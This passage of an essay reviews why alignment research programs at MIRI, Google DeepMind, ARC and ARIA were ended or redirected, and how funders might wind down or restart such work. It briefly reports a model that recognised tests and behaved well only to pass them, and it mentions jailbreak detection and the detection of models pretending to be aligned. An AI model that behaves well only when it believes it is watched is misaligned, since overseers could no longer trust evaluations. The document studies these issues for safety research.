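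When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai pointed to the earlier statements and the lack of a clear retraction. Dai also recalled hearing from a former MIRI researcher that MIRI had been recruiting people for a serious push toward artificial general intelligence, but added that by 2016 it was moving toward a more limited AI that would perform a specific task. MIRI's fundraising appeal from that year fits this account. In it, MIRI hoped for limited systems first and wanted humanity to wait before settling any permanent designs, but did not say who would build the limited systems.

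Ngo also replied that the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. This is a good defense of the research grants. A team stuck on theorems does little harm, and MIRI's 2018 tax filing lists only about $43,000 for information technology, so it was not training large AI systems then. Dai's objection still matters for what would have happened if the research had succeeded. A funder who liked the mathematics but distrusted the strategy could have supported the same researchers at a university.

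MIRI's financial accounts are evidence against the simplest version of Ngo's explanation. Open Philanthropy supplied only between a fifth and a little over a quarter of MIRI's donations from 2016 to 2018, and other donors gave generously. From 2017, Open Philanthropy also aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, so it was not depriving MIRI of funds.

The funder's grants to other groups may have done more to hold the field back by drawing young researchers toward machine learning. That effect would not show up in MIRI's accounts, but someone could look for it by asking people who entered alignment between 2015 and 2020 whether they had considered agent foundations and why they chose something else. Ngo's explanation would gain support if most cited salaries, jobs or prestige. It would be somewhat weaker if most said that the theory seemed irrelevant, although the funder may have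 shaped those opinions too.

### An intractable problem

The lack of progress on corrigibility after logical induction is the best evidence in MIRI's own record that some of its problems were harder than it had thought, but it is not very strong evidence because only a few people tried. Another reader of Ngo's retrospective made the same point about the whole field, observing that people have put far more effort into improving deep learning than into finding a theory of intelligence.

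An intractable problem is also easy to confuse with an irrelevant one. MIRI solved the problem of logical uncertainty in an idealized form, but developers had no use for the solution. Modern AI systems that prove hard theorems could help distinguish the two. If they quickly solve MIRI's remaining well-defined problems and nobody can use the solutions, MIRI was probably working on the wrong problems. If they fail after a long effort with several different methods, the problems are probably hard. A proof that no agent could meet one of MIRI's definitions would be stronger evidence, but only against that definition.

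### Too little time

MIRI's leaders say the research was going far too slowly to prevent a disaster. If time was the main obstacle, useful results should have kept arriving until the program ended, and each should have left less work to do. The record is mixed. MIRI's public grades fell in 2018, but in 2020 it was still publishing new work that it considered important. If the former team's research brings the theory closer to real systems over the next few years, that would support the leaders' explanation. If it keeps producing new definitions instead, that would suggest the program had a deeper problem.

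An earlier start would have helped more than a larger team if the theory has to develop one step at a time. MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 but did not make agent foundations its focus until 2013. According to MIRI, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 mainly on building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning. Lack of money does not fully explain the delay, because MIRI's income was $1.63 million in 2012, almost the same as in 2015, when it employed six researchers. The communities it built may have been necessary for finding those researchers.

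### Whether MIRI should have ended the program

Ending the program was a reasonable decision for MIRI, even though it could have afforded to keep the team in 2024. At 2016 prices, five researchers would have cost about $1.25 million a year, a fifth of what MIRI spent in 2024. But managers who expect a project to fail, as MIRI's did, are unlikely to recruit well for it or defend it when money gets tight, so the researchers may have been better off elsewhere.

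MIRI's refusal to pay for more technical research was a poor reason for other funders to abandon the field. One participant in an online debate argued that the refusal should count against similar work because MIRI had plenty of money and experience. It should count a little, because MIRI's leaders knew the research better than almost anyone, but not much, because they were pessimistic about nearly every approach to alignment.

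Kosoy believes that many people concluded from MIRI's defeat that any similar research was doomed. She also thinks that MIRI's extreme pessimism discourages researchers and gives them an excuse to assume that MIRI is wrong about everything, since they would be doomed if it were right. If so, ending the program harmed the field beyond the loss of one team's work. MIRI could have reduced that harm by saying which lines of research it thought had failed, which had merely run out of time, and which it had never tried.

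## Other alignment programs that were cut back or redirected

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the Alignment Research Center and the British funder ARIA have each redirected an alignment program and published their reasons. Their accounts give outsiders more to check than MIRI's did.

All three gave reasons related to the research or its alternatives. Companies also dissolve safety teams in reorganizations, to save money, or after disputes among executives, and these closures are almost no evidence about whether the research is tractable. For example, if budget cuts end 30% of both workable and unworkable programs, a program's p is the same after the cut as before.

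### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret the lists directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a question mark.

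In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to study their basic science. It hoped SAEs would make any activation readable. For much of that year, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild the original activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team later wrote in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) that it was unclear what the improvement meant, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

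The team then compared SAEs with a simpler method, the linear probe, on the practical task of recognizing prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight learned from labeled examples, then adds up the results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked for something like a list of synonyms.

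The SAE detectors did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to do better, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (guessing would score 0.5). A detector that used one SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 features fit them and handled new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

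Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations that an SAE had reconstructed. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information that the probes needed.

The SAEs did help the team notice that some of the harmless training prompts were questions while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a detector could score well by looking for question marks. The team removed such clues before the final comparison. Without the SAEs, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

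In March 2025, about a year after naming SAEs as its main focus, the team announced it was giving them lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their own result alone would not have justified this. Other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reported that SAE detectors did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions.

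Several weak results can add up to a good reason to stop. Suppose a valuable technique would beat a simpler method on 40% of practical tasks, and a poor one would do so on 5%. If the chance that SAEs are valuable starts at 50%, one loss lowers it only to 39%, but three independent losses lower it to 20%.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent test did not address the main claims for SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better detector, and that the result counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. Smith and colleagues had already admitted that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should win. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, replied that if SAEs were as valuable as people had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. His reply is a reasonable defense of cutting back, since the team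 only had to decide whether SAEs deserved so much of its time.

The team kept SAEs as a tool for finding unexpected things inside models. It said it might return to the research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

By December 2025, the team had also given up its larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now prefers to start with a safety problem and try the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, which found no misaligned behavior when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than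 this simple adjustment.

The team tries to learn within two weeks whether a new direction is working. If exploratory work has not led to a practical test by its deadline, the team recommends at most one extension, with its own time limit. The team denied changing course to prove itself useful to Google. Outsiders can compare SAEs with linear probes themselves instead of relying on that denial.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wrote that researchers were finding increasingly simple circuits (parts of a network that carry out a task) and describing them more faithfully. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* also cites interpretable circuits as a reason to expect success, though the company has a commercial interest in the field.

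Finding these circuits is real progress, but they may be the easy part. Nanda's team suspects that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on the messy part. If so, researchers would find many elegant circuits even if full reverse-engineering were unworkable. An explanation that accounts for nearly all of a capable model's performance on some task would be better evidence that full reverse-engineering can work.

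Richard Ngo objected that the new approach could discourage important discoveries, since scientists can rarely say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful. The team agreed that this might be true and that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research. It thought too many researchers were already doing so, but said this was hard to judge.

### Formal explanations at the Alignment Research Center

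The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, has kept its ambitious goal but changed its approach. It wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, then use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. Ordinary testing easily misses rare behavior, since a model that misbehaves on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. People would not need to understand ARC's explanations, because a computer would find and use them.

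ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided an early version of the plan into three steps: formally defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether an instance of a behavior has the expected explanation. ARC hoped for significant progress within six months and saw the second step as the main technical risk. It later put much of the first step and most of the third on hold.

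David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published his doubts after leaving. His central objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is that some behavior has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so ARC's method has to accept this as a brute fact. But if the method could also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it would never detect a model that was only pretending to behave well.

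A second problem is deciding what to explain first. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. An algorithm that searches for the best explanation could use up its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it finds the model's hidden motives. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for avoiding this.

Matolcsi put the full agenda's chance of success at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He worried that his estimate sounded overconfident, but said that if he raised it only for that reason, he would have to keep working at ARC because the stakes were so high. He relied on his own technical judgment instead, but later evidence cannot change an estimate of zero.

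ARC had already listed unexplained regularities as an open problem, so its researchers knew about the issue before Matolcsi described it. One of them replied that a theory that worked on neural networks would probably be useful even if the full plan failed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, and that ARC should work on it alongside the theory. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, another former critic, who had spent about three months at ARC, partly retracted earlier objections.

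Paul Christiano, one of the advisors in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, returned to lead ARC in 2026. He told Matolcsi in a reply that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts, which have no further explanation, only about the outside world. For example, ARC should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out many games. Christiano acknowledged that this makes the agenda more ambitious. It also makes failure harder to excuse, since ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward result about chess as a brute fact.

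ARC now compares its methods with random sampling, or running a network on many inputs and averaging the results. According to its matching sampling principle, some method based on a network's internal structure should always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights. ARC also announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for such networks.

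This is a clear success on a much easier problem. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden motives to find. Christiano said ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Christiano thinks the work is still worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

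ARC would risk much less time on this long shot if it could learn early whether the program was failing. If a doomed version has a 50% chance of failing visibly within a year, and a workable version never does, a year without visible failure would raise the probability that the program is workable from 10% to 18%. A visible failure would let ARC stop after one year instead of many. But Christiano did not say which result would count as failure. ARC could turn his forecast into a stopping rule by choosing a few small trained networks and a date by which its method must beat sampling on them.

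### Changes to ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

In 2025, ARIA canceled an £18 million machine-learning competition in its Safeguarded AI program and moved the money to the program's tools for building mathematical models and checking proofs about them. The program has a budget of £59 million and will run until the end of 2027.

ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs before anyone acts on them. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA said it had made the change because of the speed of AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

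ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but said the pace of progress had disproved this. Gatekeepers offer much less protection if anyone can use a dangerous model without one.

The existing application projects could run to their scheduled end, and contracts for the tools did not change. New applications would focus on cybersecurity, where AI could help prove that important software is secure. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced David Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor.

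ARIA concluded that the grant would add less than planned, without finding that mathematical guarantees were impossible. That is a good reason to move money even if p is unchanged. ARIA's judgment about AI progress is easier to check than its judgment about international politics, because the evaluator METR had measured how the models improved.

### Testing a program against a simple rival

| | Google DeepMind | ARC | ARIA |
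|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Make any activation readable | Explain networks and predict rare failures | Use AI safely with mathematical guarantees |
| Observation | SAEs lost to linear probes | Its methods beat sampling only on networks without learned structure | General AI improved faster than expected |
| Time before the change | About a year as a main goal | More than two years | Just over a year |
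| Who decided | The research team | ARC's researchers and leaders | The program director, with the chief technology officer and chief executive |
| What it kept | SAEs for exploration | The ambitious goal | The proof tools and the money |

All three groups moved people or money to related work instead of leaving alignment. They may not be typical, because they published their reasons. One reader told Nanda that most people change direction without announcing it.

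The comparison with linear probes made DeepMind's decision easier to check. Other researchers ran similar comparisons, and critics such as Marks could say exactly what they thought the test had missed. The comparison probably also sped up the decision. The team said it had learned far more from practical tasks than from reconstruction scores, and that it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion without such tasks. It regretted not using them sooner.

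The other two cases give less support to the idea that such a test speeds up decisions. ARIA acted fastest, after a conversation and a call, without running an experiment, though it too compared its plan with the simple alternative of waiting for general models to improve. At ARC, the comparison with sampling has not yet led to a decision to stop. But researchers who disagree about the odds now have a result they can watch for, which they didn't have when one put the odds at 0% and others at 10–20%.

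Comparison with a simpler method can also make a program look worse than it is. One participant in the discussion with Marks noted that simple methods are often enough to explain today's models but may not be enough for future ones. A program that prepares for more capable systems should therefore choose a task on which the simple method already works poorly. For example, ARC could test its estimates on small networks in which researchers have planted failures that occur at a known rate, but so rarely that sampling would almost never find them.

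## Closing a program so that it can be resumed

Google DeepMind's team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool and ARIA kept its proof software, so both can resume the work they cut back. A program that closes completely keeps only what its members wrote down. This leaves out much of what they remember, such as which definitions they tried first, why a promising argument fails, and which of their own published results they no longer trust. At MIRI, people could explain some of this knowledge in conversation but not in writing.

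People are also hard to replace in a small field. Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research in 2025, estimates that 50–100 full-time staff worked on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. It counts three on Kosoy's research agenda, and between one and ten on Demski's main topic, whether an AI system that modifies itself would keep its safety properties. The departure of three people would leave nobody on Kosoy's agenda, whereas sparse autoencoder research could lose ten and keep most of its staff.

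When a program closes, newcomers also lose a place to learn. AFFINE, a network for agent foundations, ran a month-long seminar for thirty people in 2026. *AFFINE a retrospective* reports that truly good mentors are scarce, so the organizers built an app that helped participants teach one another. The retrospective also criticizes most training programs for expecting results within months, which pushes beginners toward problems that somebody has already made precise.

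### What a small core is worth

A program can avoid some of these losses by keeping two or three people. The earlier case for a small team was based on the results it might produce. Even when those results wouldn't justify a team, keeping one may be worthwhile because it makes a restart possible.

Suppose p has fallen to 1.5%. With the earlier numbers, a core of two people would produce an expected 0.75 units a year in the program and 1.25 elsewhere, so keeping them in the program loses 0.5 units a year. Now suppose another group's discovery raises p to 15% three years before the deadline. A full team of eight could then produce about 26 more units in those three years than its members would elsewhere. A program without a core would get none of this if it needed all three years to find and train people. Keeping the core is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a discovery is at least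 0.5/26, or about 2% a year. At 5% a year, the expected gain from keeping the core is 1.3 units, before subtracting the 0.5 lost, and at 1% it is about 0.3.

Supporters can't set that chance as high as they like, because today's estimate of p has to equal the average of the estimates that later evidence might lead to. If p is 1.5%, the chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 15% is at most one in ten, and each year without a discovery lowers that chance. A core that exists only to wait for such evidence should therefore last a few years at most. This limit doesn't apply to better tools or a later deadline, which can make a program worthwhile without changing the probability that it is workable.

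### The last months

Writing up what failed is usually the step that takes the least effort. For each approach, the team should record the assumption it depended on, where it broke down, and whether they refuted the idea, ran out of time or never properly tried it. If eight people spend a month on this, they give up about 0.4 units of other work. With V at 1,000, the month is worthwhile if it adds more than 1 in 2,400 to the chance that somebody eventually succeeds.

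The eventual readers of a program's write-up may be AI systems. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues that even a very incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people could give it to AI researchers that would otherwise rely more on their own judgment about what to study. One reader replied that short timelines still make such research perhaps ten times less useful, since time spent on deep theory is time not spent studying current systems. This objection applies much more strongly to doing five more years of theory than to spending a month writing up the existing work.

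Publishing is harder for a program that worked in secret, as MIRI's 2017 program did. MIRI worried that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI. AIXI Labs, a theory group that started in 2026, publishes openly, largely because it doubts that enough time remains for its research to speed up AI development. If it is right, MIRI's old results are probably safer to release than they were in 2018. A member of the group admitted that the worry has some basis, so a closing team may still want to withhold some results. It can leave those with a named person and set a date to reconsider publishing them.

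The team also needs notice and money. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the team's future took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that he then had to apply for grants and jobs. If five people each lose six months this way, their field loses two and a half researcher-years. A director can reduce the loss by deciding quickly and paying people while they look for a new position. Promising this money at the start of the program also makes it easier for a team to admit failure.

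A new host can keep the group together. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) describes how Open Philanthropy did this with one of its own grantmaking programs. Open Philanthropy had decided that global health charities did more good per dollar, but it was impressed with the team and did not want to close the program. The team became an organization called Just Impact, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $50 million for its first three and a half years, which per year was roughly two-thirds of what the program had granted on average before. The money gave Just Impact time to look for other donors, and Open Philanthropy left open whether it would give more.

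### Exit grants

An exit grant is a final grant that gives an organization time to find other funding or close in an orderly way. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) records $1,866,559, enough to run that research and advocacy group for about a year. Most groups that lose a funder get much less. Its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records $423,500 for policy work on AI safety.

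Funders also do this outside AI. Open Philanthropy gave WaitList Zero, a kidney donation charity, $100,000 to last about 18 months while it secured other funding. It also gave $150,000 to Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, which matched what the group had received per year under its earlier grant.

Open Philanthropy explained that it stopped funding Future of Research because it had done less in science policy than it expected and could not properly evaluate the group. Other donors could therefore see that the decision was not a judgment of the group's work. The published description of the Center for AI Safety grant gives no reason for ending support, so donors who read it had to guess.

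An exit grant does the most good when other funders might take over. A year of funding is less useful to a theory group if the only two or three funders in the world who would consider supporting it have already said no. In that case, the departing funder might do better to spend the same amount on supporting two core researchers for several years.

### The former MIRI researchers

When MIRI's leaders parted ways with the agent foundations team in mid-2024, its members had no shared organization to join. By August, Demski had been unemployed for just over a month and had no funding. He opened a Patreon account to collect monthly contributions, but did not expect it to become his main income. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to.

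One person who tried to help at first thought dropping the team was a serious mistake. After talking with its members, this person concluded that they would be better off in an organization of their own, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than in one that had lost hope in their work. But the members had not agreed on a leader or a research plan, and another supporter of the idea thought pushing them to agree would be unwise.

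AFFINE was an attempt to build that home. It applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received little, and they went on applying separately. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists one 2025 grant to AFFINE, for $79,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At MIRI's 2016 costs, that would pay for one researcher for less than four months. In 2026, according to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, the three organizers asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage, partly to prepare a second seminar in January. They still hope to build a hub that creates and supports research organizations.

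The research itself has continued. Kosoy announced three papers on predicting sequences between April and September 2026, according to the index of *Agent foundations* posts on the forum LessWrong. Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher, set out new research directions in July, and a newer writer began a series in September on where logical induction might lead.

Newcomers have a few options besides AFFINE. One is Dovetail, a research group that Altair helps lead. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes a ten-week fellowship, funded by a grant from ARIA, that could be extended to a full-time year. Even enthusiastic undergraduates could apply. A notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) shows that Dovetail was recruiting again in April.

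AIXI Labs has a core team of three, including Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. *Announcing AIXI Labs* compares the lab's long-term aim to MIRI's old research mission. The lab has a fiscal sponsor and grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and another funder. But its founder, Cole Wyeth, has become increasingly convinced that little time may remain, and is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations to more direct safety research.

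The field survived the closure at MIRI, but the researchers lost time and security, and much of the work was left to small groups with short grants. The closure may also have eased one of the field's older problems, its narrow range of ideas, because Kosoy, Dovetail and AIXI Labs start from more varied ideas than a single team whose members MIRI had chosen for their similar taste.

### Being ready for a pause

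MIRI's policy goal of halting AI development is another reason to maintain the theory, because a halt achieves more if people use the time well. When the team left, one critic asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems it thinks somebody must eventually solve. The critic argued that even if MIRI expects smarter humans to finish the job, those people would want as much earlier work as possible.

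A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update made a similar argument about mind uploading, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. The reader wanted people to start building the field before a pause so that researchers would be ready to use the time, but noted that the argument fails if the pause lasts indefinitely.

The length of the pause also matters a lot in alignment. The table gives the chance that a workable two-stage program finishes during a pause, if each stage has a success rate of 0.2 a year.

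| Length of pause | Team is ready at the start | Team first needs three years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 26% | 6% |
| 10 years | 59% | 41% |
| 30 years | 98% | 97% |

A ready team is most valuable if the pause is fairly short, but even then, readiness justifies only modest spending on a program with long odds. If p is 1.5% and V is 1,000, being ready for a ten-year pause is worth about 2.8 units, so a 10% chance of such a pause justifies funding the two-person core for about half a year. A funder who thinks that p is 5%, or that a pause is likely, should pay for much more.

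### What other people infer from a closure

Kosoy argues that because MIRI had laid out and promoted agent foundations, many people took MIRI's defeat to mean that every approach of that kind was hopeless. Some added pessimism was reasonable, since MIRI's leaders knew the research well, but it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

Suppose an outside funder has watched a program for ten years and lowered her estimate of p from 20% to 8.4% because it produced no breakthrough. When she learns that the leaders are closing it for that reason, her estimate should barely change, since she has already counted the lack of a breakthrough. If she instead treats the closure as new evidence, twice as likely for an unworkable program as for a workable one, she will lower p to 4.4%. If her threshold for funding is 5%, this double counting will lead her to stop funding other groups in the field.

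A good closing statement gives the main reason for the decision and the evidence behind it. A theory program might write: "We are stopping because we do not expect a usable result by 2030. We have not shown that the theory is impossible. A funder who expects a later deadline should consider the two projects listed below." The statement should also say which members disagree and whether they plan to continue.

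In his 2020 statement about the 2017 program, Soares did part of this by admitting that the cause of the failure was unclear. The 2024 announcement about agent foundations gave a reason but did not discuss each line of research separately.

When a funder ends its support, its praise for the work helps more if it also gives money. Robinson and Berger called criminal justice reform an important and underfunded cause and recommended the departing team to other donors. Their praise was credible because Open Philanthropy was giving the team $50 million. A smaller funder could offer to match the first $100,000 that a closing group raises elsewhere.

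### A condition for reopening

The people closing a program should also write down what would justify restarting it. "If the field makes progress" is too vague, because supporters could use it to reopen the program at any time and critics could use it to keep the program closed forever. Like a stopping rule, a restart condition should specify an observation, a date, and a judge who would not gain from the restart.

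AI's progress in mathematics is the obvious candidate for a reason to resume a theory program that closes in late 2026. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI published ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with certificates from Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A small team can now attempt theorems that would once have taken specialists years.

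Speeding up proofs doesn't speed up the rest of the research. Suppose a team spends half its time on proofs and half on choosing problems and definitions. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.18. With V at 1,000 and c still at 5, the threshold for continuing falls from 5% to about 2.8%. Even if proofs took no time, λ would only double. If proofs take up a fifth of the team's time, which may be closer to the truth in agent foundations, making them ten times faster raises λ only to 0.12.

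It therefore matters who will choose the problems, and AI has done poorly at that so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reported weak results when AI models had to choose between safety research proposals. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions from two unpublished papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

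Theorists' own experience with AI models is mixed. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one theorist reports that a colleague tries to give them problems at least once a day, and that they are good at finding known facts and writing code but almost always useless for anything new. The two were still testing the latest models. Demski, by contrast, says in *AFFINE a retrospective* that Claude 4.8 passed "some sort of tipping point" and lets him keep making progress. The AFFINE seminar's organizers expect that finding the right questions will limit research from now on.

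A restart condition for a program with a two-person core could therefore have two parts, which outside judges check every six months until the end of 2028:

1. The core states ten of its open problems precisely enough for Lean. AI systems settle at least five of them within a month, for less than $50,000 in total.
2. Someone can choose problems well. Either a model agrees with experts as often as other experts do on a new set of theory proposals, or two researchers whose earlier choices led to useful results agree to spend at least half of their time on the program.

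If both parts are met, the funder pays for four people for a year, with a new stopping rule. If only the first is met, the core uses the new tools but hires nobody, because it would mostly produce theorems faster without knowing which ones matter. If the second part is still unmet at the end of 2028, the core closes too.

The judges should set the first part aside if the core has chosen easy problems. To prevent this, an outsider could pick the ten from a longer list. After the proofs of 2026, a program with well-stated problems has a good chance of meeting the first part soon. The second part depends more on people, and a funder will find it easier to meet if the researchers who used to choose the problems still work in the field.
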